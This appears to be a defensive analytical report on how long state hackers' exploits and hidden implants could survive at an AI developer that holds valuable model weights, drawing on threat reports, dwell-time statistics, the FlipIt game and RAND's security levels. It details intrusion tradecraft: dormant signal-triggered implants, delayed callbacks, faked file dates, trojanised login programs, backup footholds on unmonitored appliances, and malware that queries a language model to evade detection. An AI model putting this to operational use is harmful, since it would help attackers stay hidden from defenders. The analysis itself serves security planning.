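Google's security analysts reached a somewhat different view in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. The number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws the analysts thought AI had found would let an attacker run code remotely, against 26 per cent of the others. Google attributes this mostly to researchers pointing AI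 agents at important infrastructure and at the boundaries that protect sensitive privileges. States look for flaws in the same places, so this choice of targets, which makes AI look more capable than it is, also makes it a greater threat to a state's reserve of exploits.

Exploitation stayed rare, with attackers using about one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026. But they exploited more flaws in total, 141 in eight months against 127 in all of 2025. Most of the growth came from flaws that already had a patch, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, also reports. Google's analysts suspect that attackers use AI to study patches and turn them into exploits. The average number of zero-days in use each month rose more slowly, from eight in 2025 to eleven in 2026, although Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, notes that the monthly count jumped to 22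 in August.

These figures count exploited flaws, so they don't directly measure reserves of unused exploits. The August jump could mean that attackers are finding more zero-days with AI, that they are using old ones before somebody else finds them, or that defenders are getting better at detecting them. One month of data is too little to choose between these explanations.

### From a found flaw to an installed fix

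A flaw that someone has found can still be exploited until the vendor fixes it and the target installs the fix. Both steps are slow, and AI has sped them up much less than it has sped up finding flaws.

Anthropic found that a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported. Companies that scan their own code have done better. Users of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they did not have to rely on volunteers to write the fixes.

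VulnCheck finds the record of fixing open-source flaws even poorer than Anthropic's dashboard suggests. It counted only 217 flaws that the public ledger marks as fixed, just 15 more than in September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings over the same period. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this criticism against Anthropic's numbers and thought it only partly fair. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Some maintainers also fix flaws without telling anyone.

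After that, the owner of each machine has to install the patch. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a personal site that collects figures from the security industry, reports that organisations take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix serious flaws in web software, and projects no improvement in 2026. It cites Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, for the average gap between a patch and the first known attack, which fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and five days in 2023. The estimate for 2025 is minus seven, meaning that the typical attack came a week before there was a patch. Garrity's median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of attack also fell, from 120 days to 80. His list includes many add-ons for website software, which may partly explain why his figures are longer. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now advises patching the most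 dangerous flaws within three days.

An AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven, which shows how little time a careful owner may have. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had uncovered an AI framework built to analyse patches and produce exploits from them, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the framework had done so in real attacks.

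A state's secret exploit still works for some weeks against a target that has not installed the patch. But criminals who break in through the same flaw may attract so much attention that the owner investigates and finds every intruder, including the state.

### Are the stockpiles emptying?

The boldest claim about AI bug-finding is that defenders will find nearly every flaw and leave attackers with no stored exploits. One analyst's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and fuzzing, has found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws as this one did. The argument is that nobody had looked for flaws in most of this code before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot for anyone who reads the right lines.

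Two independent scans would allow a better estimate of the share of flaws that a scan finds. If the second scan finds 80 flaws and the first found 60 of those, that suggests the first finds about 75 per cent of what is there. Two similar models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too high. The closest thing to such a test so far is GPT-5.5's search for known flaws in May, which succeeded 28 per cent of the time. That is far below the 75 per cent in the example, though a software maker can scan its code many times and models have improved since.

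Even if the guess is right, it applies only to code the models have scanned. Anthropic's open-source scan covered more than 1,000 projects and the partners number about 200, which leaves out most of the world's software. Much of the rest is closed, meaning only its maker has the source code. Microsoft has its own AI scanner, MDASH (CyberScoop, 2026), but a small manufacturer of office gateways may not have one. A state that wants its exploits to last would look for flaws in products like those gateways.

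Models may also miss some kinds of flaw, such as errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations and subtle weaknesses in the design of encryption, both of which are hard to see by reading code. Other supposed blind spots have turned out to be smaller. Anthropic's public list, for example, contains more than a dozen flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up, a kind once considered hard to spot. According to Epoch, Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw. This is bad for a state whose own elite researchers built its stock of exploits, since the model finds the same kinds of flaw they do.

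Defenders who fix the most severe flaws first will leave many minor ones in place. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, noted that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit. An attacker with a similar model can do the same with the minor flaws left unfixed.

Attackers can also use AI to refill their stocks of exploits. Google has observed attackers using language models to develop exploits, and *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) describes the first known zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI. Powerful models are not confined to one company's partners. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. Attackers could also steal from the backlog of unpatched flaws.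 For a flaw it has not yet reported, Anthropic publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the flaw, but a thief who copied the full records would have thousands of flaws to choose from.

How much this refilling helps a state depends on what it could already do. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the major signals-intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years, and that Mythos mainly makes those abilities cheaper. On that view, AI brings defenders closer to what the best attackers could already do, and the strongest states gain the least from it, while weaker states and criminals, who had few exploits to lose, gain more.

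The effect on any one exploit depends heavily on the program it attacks. If Mythos Preview found three-quarters of the severe flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla fixed them all, then a secret Firefox exploit had about a one in four chance of surviving the spring of 2026. In the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had fixed 629 of 37,966 possible flaws seven months after the launch, which is under 2 per cent. The true share for severe flaws is probably higher, because Anthropic reports those first and some fixes go uncounted. Even so, most secret exploits against these projects will have survived the scan so far. But many of them may rely on flaws that the scan has found and maintainers have not yet fixed, and their holders cannot tell which.

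### A chain with spares, if half of all exploits are lost each year

At RAND's loss rate, a state that holds five interchangeable exploits for each of four steps has a 98 per cent chance of still having a working chain after three years. Nobody has measured the loss rate since AI models began to read code in bulk. As an illustration, if the state now lost half of its exploits every year, the loss rate r would be 0.69, nearly five times RAND's 0.145.

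Each exploit then has a 12.5 per cent chance of lasting three years. Each step therefore has a 49 per cent chance of keeping at least one of its five exploits, and the chance that every step in the chain does so is about 6 per cent.

| Years of waiting | Chain works, RAND's loss rate | Chain works, half lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 88% |
| 2 | over 99% | 34% |
| 3 | 98% | 6% |

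The spares are enough for a year, but after that the chance of success falls fast. To restore it to 98 per cent after three years, the state would need about 40 exploits for each step, or 160 in all. At RAND's estimate of $30,000 each, the labour would cost only $4.8 million, but finding 40 different ways through each step would be far harder than paying for them.

The calculation also assumes that the state loses each exploit independently of the others, and shared scanning makes this less true than it was at the time of RAND's study. Suppose one round of scanning finds and removes three-quarters of the severe flaws in every program the chain attacks, and the state holds five exploits for each step. If chance alone decides which flaws the models miss, each step has a 76 per cent chance of keeping at least one exploit, and the whole chain has a 34 per cent chance of surviving. But the same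 team may have found all five exploits in the same program with the same methods, which would make them much alike. If the scan finds either all five or none, each step has only a 25 per cent chance of surviving, and the chain has a 0.4 per cent chance. The real figure should be somewhere between 0.4 and 34 per cent, and spares against programs that nobody scans would bring it closer to 34.

Replacing lost exploits quickly helps more than storing spares. At RAND's loss rate, with 52 days to replace each one, a chain of four exploits without spares was ready 92 per cent of the time. If the state loses half its exploits each year, that drops to 69 per cent. If AI also cuts the replacement time to a week, it rises to 95 per cent. But a software maker that scans its code thoroughly before every release would leave fewer and fewer flaws for the state's own models to find.

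## How long implants and footholds stay undiscovered

If software makers fix flaws faster, a state has more reason to break in early and wait inside the target's network. A patch fixes the flaw, but it doesn't remove an intruder who has already left an implant or copied an administrator's password. The state then keeps its access mainly by going unnoticed. Half of discovered intrusions are found within about two weeks, but spies often stay hidden for months, and a few have stayed hidden for years.

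### What gives an intruder away

Many implants regularly contact a server on the internet for instructions, and the victim's network may record each contact. In *China-Nexus Threat Group ‘Velvet Ant’ Abuses F5 Load Balancers for Persistence*, the security company Sygnia describes an implant that did so every hour. Such traffic stands out most on machines that have little need to use the internet. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, a report by Google's security analysts on suspected Chinese spies, write that the management side of an appliance such as a firewall should normally contact only its maker, to fetch updates or send crash reports.

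An intruder with a stolen password may need no implant, but logging in from an unusual machine or at an unusual hour can still reveal the intrusion. Yoder and colleagues followed spies who copied sensitive machines mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, or 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. In at least one case the spies created an account to install their implant and deleted the account shortly afterwards, but the system's logs kept a record of both events.

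An implant is also a file, and it usually changes a startup script so it runs again after a restart. Anyone who compares the machine with a clean copy can find the change. Deleting the implant may not hide the intrusion, since investigators in several of these cases found it in old backups after it was gone from the machine.

Many victims learn of an intrusion from somebody else. In the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in the other 14 per cent (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom. Without those cases, outsiders account for about two-fifths of discoveries. The spies behind BRICKSTORM, the implant in Yoder and colleagues' report, made it harder for a discovery at one victim to expose the others, since no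 samples the analysts recovered from different victims shared a control address.

### Implants that wait for a signal

An intruder can avoid much of this risk by being less active. GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, describes "sleeper cells", malicious code that stays inactive for months or years and responds only to a signal its operator knows. Sleeper cells open no network ports and make no regular contact with a control server, so a defender who watches for odd connections won't see any.

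BPFDoor, an implant for Linux computers that became widely known around 2021, runs inside the core of the operating system and inspects traffic that the machine receives anyway. It does nothing until a message with the right pattern arrives, and then gives the operator a way in. Rapid7's *BPFdoor in Telecom Networks* (2026) describes a China-linked group that has placed it deep in telecommunications networks. It also describes newer versions that accept the signal inside ordinary encrypted web traffic. Daxin, a Windows implant that the security company Symantec analyses in *Daxin Returns*, also waits for incoming traffic. It then takes over an existing, legitimate connection, so its operator doesn't have to open a new one.

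Searching a machine can reveal an implant even if it stays silent. Rapid7 has published a free scanner for one such implant, BPFDoor. After intruders stole customer data from SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, a government team searched all 42,605 of its servers in six rounds. It found 33 types of malware, 27 of them variants of BPFDoor, on 28 servers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025). The team's previous report, in May, had listed only 23 infected servers, so even a team that knew what to look for did not find everything at once.

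The intruder may also have left traces before it went silent. One of SK Telecom's servers restarted abnormally in February 2022, about six months after the break-in. The company handled the matter internally and checked only one of the infected server's six logs. A vice-minister of science later said the other five could have revealed BPFDoor.

### Checking whether silent access still works

If an implant contacts its operator every hour, the operator learns almost at once when it is gone. If the implant only waits for a signal, the operator can't tell whether it still works until they send one. Software makers announce most patches, but a company doesn't announce that it has replaced a server. After three years without contact, the state can only estimate the odds that its implant still works.

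Sending the signal shows whether the access still works, but it gives the defender something to record. Suppose each check has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered. Monthly checks then add a risk of about 11 per cent a year, against about 2 per cent for two checks a year. But a state that checks monthly learns of a loss after two weeks on average, instead of three months. The 1 per cent is invented, and the real risk must vary a great deal with how closely the defender watches the machine.

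An implant that still replies may already have been discovered. Sygnia's investigators once found an infected file server, installed extra monitoring on it, and watched the intruders send commands through it.

Some implants contact their operators automatically, but rarely. One BRICKSTORM sample had a timer that kept it from contacting its control server until a set date months ahead. The intruders installed it after the victim had begun investigating them, presumably so that it would outlast the clean-up. The delay avoided months of traffic, but it also kept the intruders from knowing whether the implant worked during that time.

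A state can also keep several footholds and use only one. The BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through at least one implant and kept two or more infected appliances as backups. However, backups give defenders more to find. If each of three implants has a 10 per cent chance of discovery in a year, there is a 27 per cent chance that defenders find at least one. If that discovery leads them to the other two, the intruder is worse off than with a single implant. If each discovery reveals only one implant, the chance of losing all three within the year is 0.1 per cent.

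Defenders can miss backup footholds. In late 2023, Sygnia helped a large organisation where a China-linked group it calls Velvet Ant had been present for about three years. After a first clean-up, the group went back to using malware that had lain dormant for months on old Windows Server 2003 machines that lacked the organisation's monitoring software. Sygnia cleaned up again, but new infections appeared several days later. The group was now getting in through a load balancer, a device that spreads traffic across servers. One team had started setting it up years earlier for a disaster-recovery project that the team never finished, and the clean-up had missed it because it was not supposed to be running.

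This is one of the clearest published examples of an intruder keeping footholds in reserve and using them later. The implant on the load balancer was also the one that contacted its control server every hour. An implant that communicates often can evidently outlast a quieter one if it is on a forgotten machine and the quieter one is on a machine that people check.

### Dwell times in Mandiant's 2025 cases

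Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. This is a poor guide to how long patient spies go undetected, because it includes criminals who want money quickly and often reveal themselves. Ransomware attackers, who lock up a victim's systems and demand payment, were the ones who alerted the victim in 44 per cent of cases. The median was 122 days for espionage alone, and the same for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers.

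The overall median therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of those Mandiant tracked in its 2025 investigations, double the previous year's share, while the share of groups seeking money fell from 55 to 41 per cent. Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to espionage and the North Korean workers, so the increase doesn't show that defenders became slower at catching any given kind of intruder.

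BRICKSTORM went undiscovered much longer, for 393 days on average (*M-Trends 2026* gives "nearly 400 days"; Kutscher, 2026). The intruders put it on network appliances and on the VMware systems that run companies' virtual machines. The usual monitoring software, endpoint detection and response, doesn't run on either.

The intruders read the mail of selected employees, downloaded source code and copied machines that held passwords, rather than saving their access for later. Yoder and colleagues think some of the stolen material could help the intruders develop new zero-days. If so, a foothold in a technology company can also add to a state's stock of exploits.

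The 122-day figure for espionage in general is a median and the 393-day figure for BRICKSTORM is an average, so the two are not directly comparable. If footholds are lost at a constant rate, the median is 0.69 times the average. BRICKSTORM's median would then be about 272 days, a little over twice the figure for espionage in general.

The 393-day figure may also be too low. Organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, and in many of the BRICKSTORM cases the record of the first break-in had already expired. Investigators can then date an intrusion only from the oldest remaining trace.

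### The longest known intrusions

Rapid7 does not say how long the BPFDoor implants it found in telecommunications networks had been there, but the SK Telecom case has firm dates. The government's final report dated the first break-in to 6 August 2021. According to TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach*, the intruders gained a second foothold in a customer authentication system in June 2022 and took the data on 18 April 2025, by which time they had been inside for three years and eight months.

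Moon (2025), in *Who hacked South Korea's largest telecom, and why?*, reported investigators' interim finding that the first malware arrived on 15 June 2022, but the final report put the date ten months earlier. It is unknown whether the access lay dormant in between. The surviving records showed no earlier leak, but there were no logs for two and a half years.

The theft seems to have ended the intrusion. Telco Magazine's *SK Telecom Face Mammoth US$97m Data Breach Fine* reports that SK Telecom noticed unusual traffic flows and notified the authorities on 22 April. By then the intruders had 9.82 gigabytes of SIM data covering nearly all its subscribers. A state that waited years to steal model weights would similarly have to stay hidden and then move the data out.

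Velvet Ant also carried out the longest of these intrusions with solid evidence for its dates, which Sygnia calls Operation Highland. The group used internet-facing systems to reach a network with no direct internet connection and, as The Hacker News (2026) reports, spent "close to a decade" there. It replaced the Linux programs that check passwords at login with altered copies. Some copies accepted a secret password, and others recorded real users' passwords. Changing passwords did not shut the intruders out, because the altered programs could steal the new ones too.

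The altered programs logged stolen passwords and typed commands, and these logs helped investigators trace the activity back to 2016 (Mitchell, 2026, *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*). The intruders had little reason to falsify dates in their own logs, so 2016 is fairly firm, though it doesn't prove that they had unbroken access from then on. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) has "more than a decade" in its headline and "up to 10 years" in its text, but the evidence supports only the second. The intruders were using this access to collect passwords and take sensitive data out of the isolated network.

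Suspected Chinese spies exploited a zero-day flaw in Dell's backup software for more than a year and a half before it became public. Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026), in *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT*, found that Dell had left a default administrator password in RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines, and that anyone who knew it could take full control of the machine. The oldest attack they identified dates from mid-2024, and they published their findings in February 2026. This is how long the flaw was in use, not how long the spies stayed inside any one victim's network.

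The implants in the Dell case were in contact with their control servers when investigators found them. In September 2025, the month Google published its report on BRICKSTORM, the intruders replaced BRICKSTORM with a new implant called GRIMBOLT. Ukhanov and colleagues could not tell whether the replacement was a reaction to the investigations or a routine upgrade.

The longest suspected intrusion has the weakest evidence. In May 2026, Symantec found an identical copy of Daxin, an implant it had first described in 2022, running at the Taiwanese subsidiary of a multinational high-tech manufacturer. Next to it was a previously unknown implant that Symantec named Stupig. Both files have compile dates, which record when they were built, from early 2013. Symantec concludes that the intruders may have been there for 13 years.

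A compile date gives only the earliest time at which the intruders could have installed the file. They could have put a program from 2013 on the machine in 2020. They could also have edited the date, though Symantec thinks this unlikely because the two files' dates are only a few weeks apart. Symantec received no data from the machine before 12 May 2026, so the installation date is unknown and the dwell time could be anything up to 13 years. File dates are weak evidence in general. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, explains that intruders often copy the dates of legitimate files in the same folder. Those files are usually older, so the intrusion would look older too.

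It is also unclear whether Daxin lay dormant. Symantec describes it as in active use but also writes that the operation behind it "went quiet", and the company reports no thefts or commands from earlier years. Four days after Symantec's software first detected Stupig, a copy turned up under a new name. The intruders may have installed it in response to the detection, or they may have left it as a backup during the original break-in.

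Symantec had described this file four years before the discovery, but publishing an implant's traces can expose a copy only on machines where somebody looks for them.

According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Caught Deep Within Telecom Backbone Infrastructure*, CISA confirmed in early 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had been "pre-positioning" across American organisations, which means gaining access for possible later use.

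### What dwell times imply about survival

Assuming a constant loss rate gives a simple forecast from these figures. A mean of 400 days implies a rate of 365/400, or 0.91 a year, so the probability of surviving one year is exp(-0.91), or about 40 per cent. The table compares this with the median for espionage and RAND's average life for an exploit.

| Years of waiting | Foothold, median of 122 days | Foothold, mean of 400 days | Stored exploit, mean of 6.9 years |
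|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 40% | 87% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 6% | 65% |

Dwell times leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the near-zero odds they imply of hiding in a network for three years may be too low. RAND could count exploits that were still secret, but only the intruders have a full list of footholds.

Counting only the footholds that defenders discover could greatly understate how long footholds last. Suppose a state plants 100 footholds and defenders find 50 of them within three years, after 393 days on average, while the other 50 are still in place then. A company that studied only the 50 discoveries would report a mean of 393 days and might conclude that 6 per cent of footholds last three years, when half did. RAND's method would divide the total time that all 100 footholds were in place, 74,400 days, by the 50 discoveries, giving a mean life of about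 four years.

Nobody knows what share of intrusions stays hidden, but there are signs that it is not small. When Google published its BRICKSTORM report in September 2025, it expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. An intrusion that began in 2024 and is found in 2027 will not raise the average time to discovery until then.

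Some intrusions are also missing from the statistics because the victims discover them but do not report them. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the telecommunications company KT learned in March 2024 that its servers were infected with malware, including BPFDoor (PIPC, 2026). The infected servers included 38 in its IT service network. KT did not report the infections and later deleted logs from ten of the servers.

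For all these reasons, the chance that a foothold stays undiscovered is higher than the table suggests, by an unknown amount. But an undiscovered foothold may still stop working, for instance when the owner rebuilds the machine, and dwell times leave out all losses of that kind.

Famous cases bias estimates the other way, making hidden access seem to last longer than it usually does, because security companies are more likely to publicise an intrusion that lasted ten years than one that lasted ten days. A state that based its plans on Operation Highland would therefore overestimate how long its own access was likely to last.

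The extreme cases suggest that no single loss rate fits every foothold. With a constant rate and a mean lifetime of 400 days, only about one foothold in 9,000 would last ten years. If Operation Highland lasted that long, either China-linked groups have planted thousands of comparable footholds, or some footholds face a far lower loss rate than the average. Lower rates seem more likely, given where the long-lived footholds were. Velvet Ant hid in an isolated network, inside login programs that nobody checked, and in the earlier case on a load balancer that people had forgotten. The machine infected with Daxin was sending no data to Symantec.

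Footholds are probably also like exploits in that the badly hidden ones are discovered first, so one that has lasted a year should be safer than a new one. Most of the footholds behind these figures were in use. One that makes no contact at all should stay undiscovered longer, though no public study has measured how much longer.

### Whether AI is shortening dwell times

AI systems could plausibly find intruders faster, because much of the work consists of reading records that nobody has time to read. In 2022, SK Telecom had six logs from an infected server and checked only one. A model that read all six might have ended the intrusion three years before the theft. AI could plausibly also help in cases like Operation Highland, where the remedy The Hacker News describes is the repetitive job of comparing login programs with known good copies. *The Economics of Dwell Time* (2026), a promotional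 article in The Hacker News, argues that monitoring systems built around AI can cut dwell time by connecting signals from different machines and putting the urgent alerts first, but it gives no measurements of dwell time before and after such systems were introduced.

The available measurements are ambiguous. The share of victims who found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves rose from 43 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2025, which suggests better monitoring. But Mandiant doesn't attribute the rise to AI, and median dwell time grew in the same year. The figures also end in December 2025, before the strongest models of 2026.

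AI has given defenders more alerts to sort through. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in companies' security centres rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1 per cent were noise and 5.8 per cent were genuine security risks. The extra work for analysts can help patient intruders stay hidden. Attackers also use AI directly, and Mandiant has seen malware that queries a language model while it runs to evade detection.

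Models also can't analyze records that don't exist. The BRICKSTORM intruders chose machines that cannot run the usual monitoring software, and the logs of their arrival had often expired. Daxin was discovered in the same month that the infected machine first reported any data. Extending monitoring to neglected machines and keeping logs longer would probably do more to expose such footholds than a better model would.

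Dwell times could also give a misleading picture of AI's effect. If defenders suddenly became good at finding old intrusions, they would discover footholds that had been in place for years, and the average dwell time of that year's discoveries would rise. It would fall only after they had worked through the backlog. The two oldest cases here, Daxin and Operation Highland, became public within a few weeks of each other in mid-2026, but Symantec and Sygnia don't attribute either discovery to AI, and two cases are too few to indicate a trend.

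## How rebuilding and tighter security cut off access at an AI developer

An intruder can lose access to a network even if nobody notices the intrusion, and dwell times do not account for these losses. For example, a technician may unknowingly remove an implant by reinstalling the software on a slow server. A stolen password can stop working when the employee it belonged to leaves, and access through a remote-access program can end when the company switches to a new one.

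Access can also keep working after it stops being useful. Suppose a state hides an implant in the computing cluster where an AI developer trains its models. Two years later, the developer trains its next model in another building and keeps the old cluster for testing. The state can still reach the implant, but the new weights never pass through the machine it is on.

These losses add to the risk of discovery. With a mean dwell time of 400 days, a foothold has about a 6 per cent chance of lasting three years. If routine changes also removed half of all footholds each year, the yearly loss rate would rise from 0.91 to 1.6, and the three-year chance would fall to 0.8 per cent. The one-half figure is invented, and the true share depends on how often the developer rebuilds its systems.

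### FlipIt, a game of silent takeovers

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known model of this contest. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Each can take control of it by pressing a button, but every press takes money or effort. Neither player sees the other's presses, so a player finds out who had control only by pressing. A press by the defender might represent reinstalling the server or changing the password, while a press by the attacker represents another break-in.

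Each player's payoff is the share of time in control minus the cost of the moves:

benefit = (share of time in control) − (cost per move × moves per year)

In the simplest version, each player moves at regular intervals from a random starting point. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the chance of a break-in between two resets is the attacker's rate divided by the defender's. The break-in happens at a random point between the resets, so on average the attacker controls the system for half of that interval. The attacker's share of the time is therefore the attacker's rate divided by twice the defender's.

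Suppose the attacker breaks in once a year, and each break-in costs as much as a fifth of a year's control is worth.

| Defender's resets per year | Attacker's share of time | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.125 − 0.2 = −0.075 |

With four resets a year, the attacker is better off not attacking. Each break-in gives about six and a half weeks of control on average but costs the equivalent of more than ten, so breaking in more often would not help. In general, attacks are no longer worthwhile once the number of resets per year exceeds 1 divided by twice the attacker's cost per break-in, measured in years of control. Here that threshold is 2.5 resets a year.

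Van Dijk and colleagues note that their model fits an attacker who wants lasting control, as opposed to "a one-time mission". A thief of model weights needs to copy the file only once, so they may keep trying even when the effort is far more than a few weeks of control would justify. But if the developer really retakes every system each quarter, this attacker can't hold one for more than three months either. A foothold from 2026 would be gone by 2029, and the state would have to break in again shortly before the theft, with whatever exploits still worked.

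Both the type and the timing of a reset matter. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that reinstalling a machine's software recovers it from an intruder who used a zero-day, but patching it does not. If the defender resets on a fixed schedule, an attacker who can learn when the last reset happened can break in just after each one and control the resource most of the time. This can be easy to learn, since someone with a stolen password only has to try it to see whether the owner has changed it. Resetting at random intervals removes this advantage.

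Frequent resets are practical only if each one takes little effort. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines, simulated computers that run on shared hardware, because an operator can rebuild one from a clean copy far more easily than a physical server.

*FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended the game to several resources, because a real network contains many things to control. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes two versions of this extension. In one, the attacker has to hold every resource at once, and in the other, any one is enough. Both versions apply to an intruder at an AI developer. To stay in the network, the intruder needs only one foothold to survive. If a rebuild has an independent 90 per cent chance of removing each of three footholds, the chance that at least one survives is about 27 per cent. But to take the weights, the intruder needs a working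 login, a route to the storage and a way to get the data out. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of still working after three years, the chance that all three do is 12.5 per cent.

### What RAND's security levels ask for

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sets out five security levels for AI developers. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and the measures probably needed to stop them, including all the measures from the levels below. The table lists the measures that matter most to an intruder seeking long-term access.

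| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures that threaten long-held access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Fairly frequent updates; logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who take easy opportunities | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; logs of sensitive activity |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No permanent access to weights; frequent searches for intruders; frequent comparison of software with a clean copy |
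| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Weights on separate machines; hardware limits on outgoing data; audits of all hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production; strict limits on who supplies software and hardware |

At SL3, the developer has to install critical security updates on staff computers within two days and on production systems within seven. It can also compare its running machines with a "gold image", a protected reference copy of the software that guards the weights. This comparison should catch changes like Velvet Ant's altered login programs.

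RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts agreed on the lower levels but not on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers' security staff, wants developers to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for a network with no outside connections. The weights sit within that network in an even more restricted zone that runs only code the developer has tested and signed. Much of this, including shielded buildings and security features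 that chip makers have to design in, takes years to prepare. A developer that has not prepared will be unable to isolate its weights quickly when a much stronger model arrives.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic applies stricter rules as its models become more capable, using a scale called AI Safety Levels. It put the third level into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main changes among more than 100 new security controls.

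An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights now has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved programs. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure it called preliminary and experimental. At that time 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or in closely related roles.

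Anthropic said these measures were meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and unfocused state attacks. It excluded state hackers who target it specifically, so it did not claim that the measures would stop the patient attacker considered here. They may still hinder such an attacker, and the company may have other defences.

The company's policy log (last updated in May 2026) also contains its October 2024 security plans, in which Anthropic (2026) says it will require teams to define all new production systems in code. A company can rebuild a machine automatically from that code, and an implant that is not in the code does not come back. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend this kind of easy reset. But the plan covers only new systems and gives no date for rebuilding the old ones.

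In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says early discussions left it sceptical that isolated networks are feasible in the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. As of 5 May 2026, its goals include "moonshot" research projects on security, with target dates in September. If Anthropic is right about isolated networks, an attacker who gained access in 2026 might not face one until 2028 or later.

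These documents omit much that an attacker would want to know, including figures for how often Anthropic reinstalls its servers, replaces hardware, moves work between clouds or changes its internal tools. Anthropic (2026) says the published roadmap has gaps partly because it doesn't want to tell attackers too much about its current protections. Anthropic's employees and board see the full version. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker says that developers' actual security levels are not public and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

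Model releases give a rough idea of how quickly things change at an AI developer. Within a year of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had announced Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Each model has its own weights, so a state that had located one model's weights would have to locate the next model's too, perhaps several times in three years. Releases are weak evidence of how often the machines change, since a developer can keep several generations of models on the same storage.

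### What survives a rebuild

A company that reinstalls all its servers may leave network appliances such as firewalls and load balancers untouched. The BRICKSTORM implants were on appliances of this kind. To remove such an implant, the developer has to know the appliance exists and rebuild it too.

**Firmware.** Reinstalling a computer replaces its operating system but usually leaves its firmware, the software stored in the chips of components such as network cards. An implant in firmware can survive a reinstall and even a change of hard disk. RAND's SL3 update schedule includes firmware, and SL4 calls for an audit of the source code on all hardware. In 2024 RAND considered network cards and graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, a particularly large gap.

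Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to sign a record of the software they started with, using a key locked in the hardware, so that another machine can check the record before sending the chip any weights. Current chips fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, memory protection and code checks depend on the host computer's main processor. Chip makers' security models also generally exclude physical attacks.

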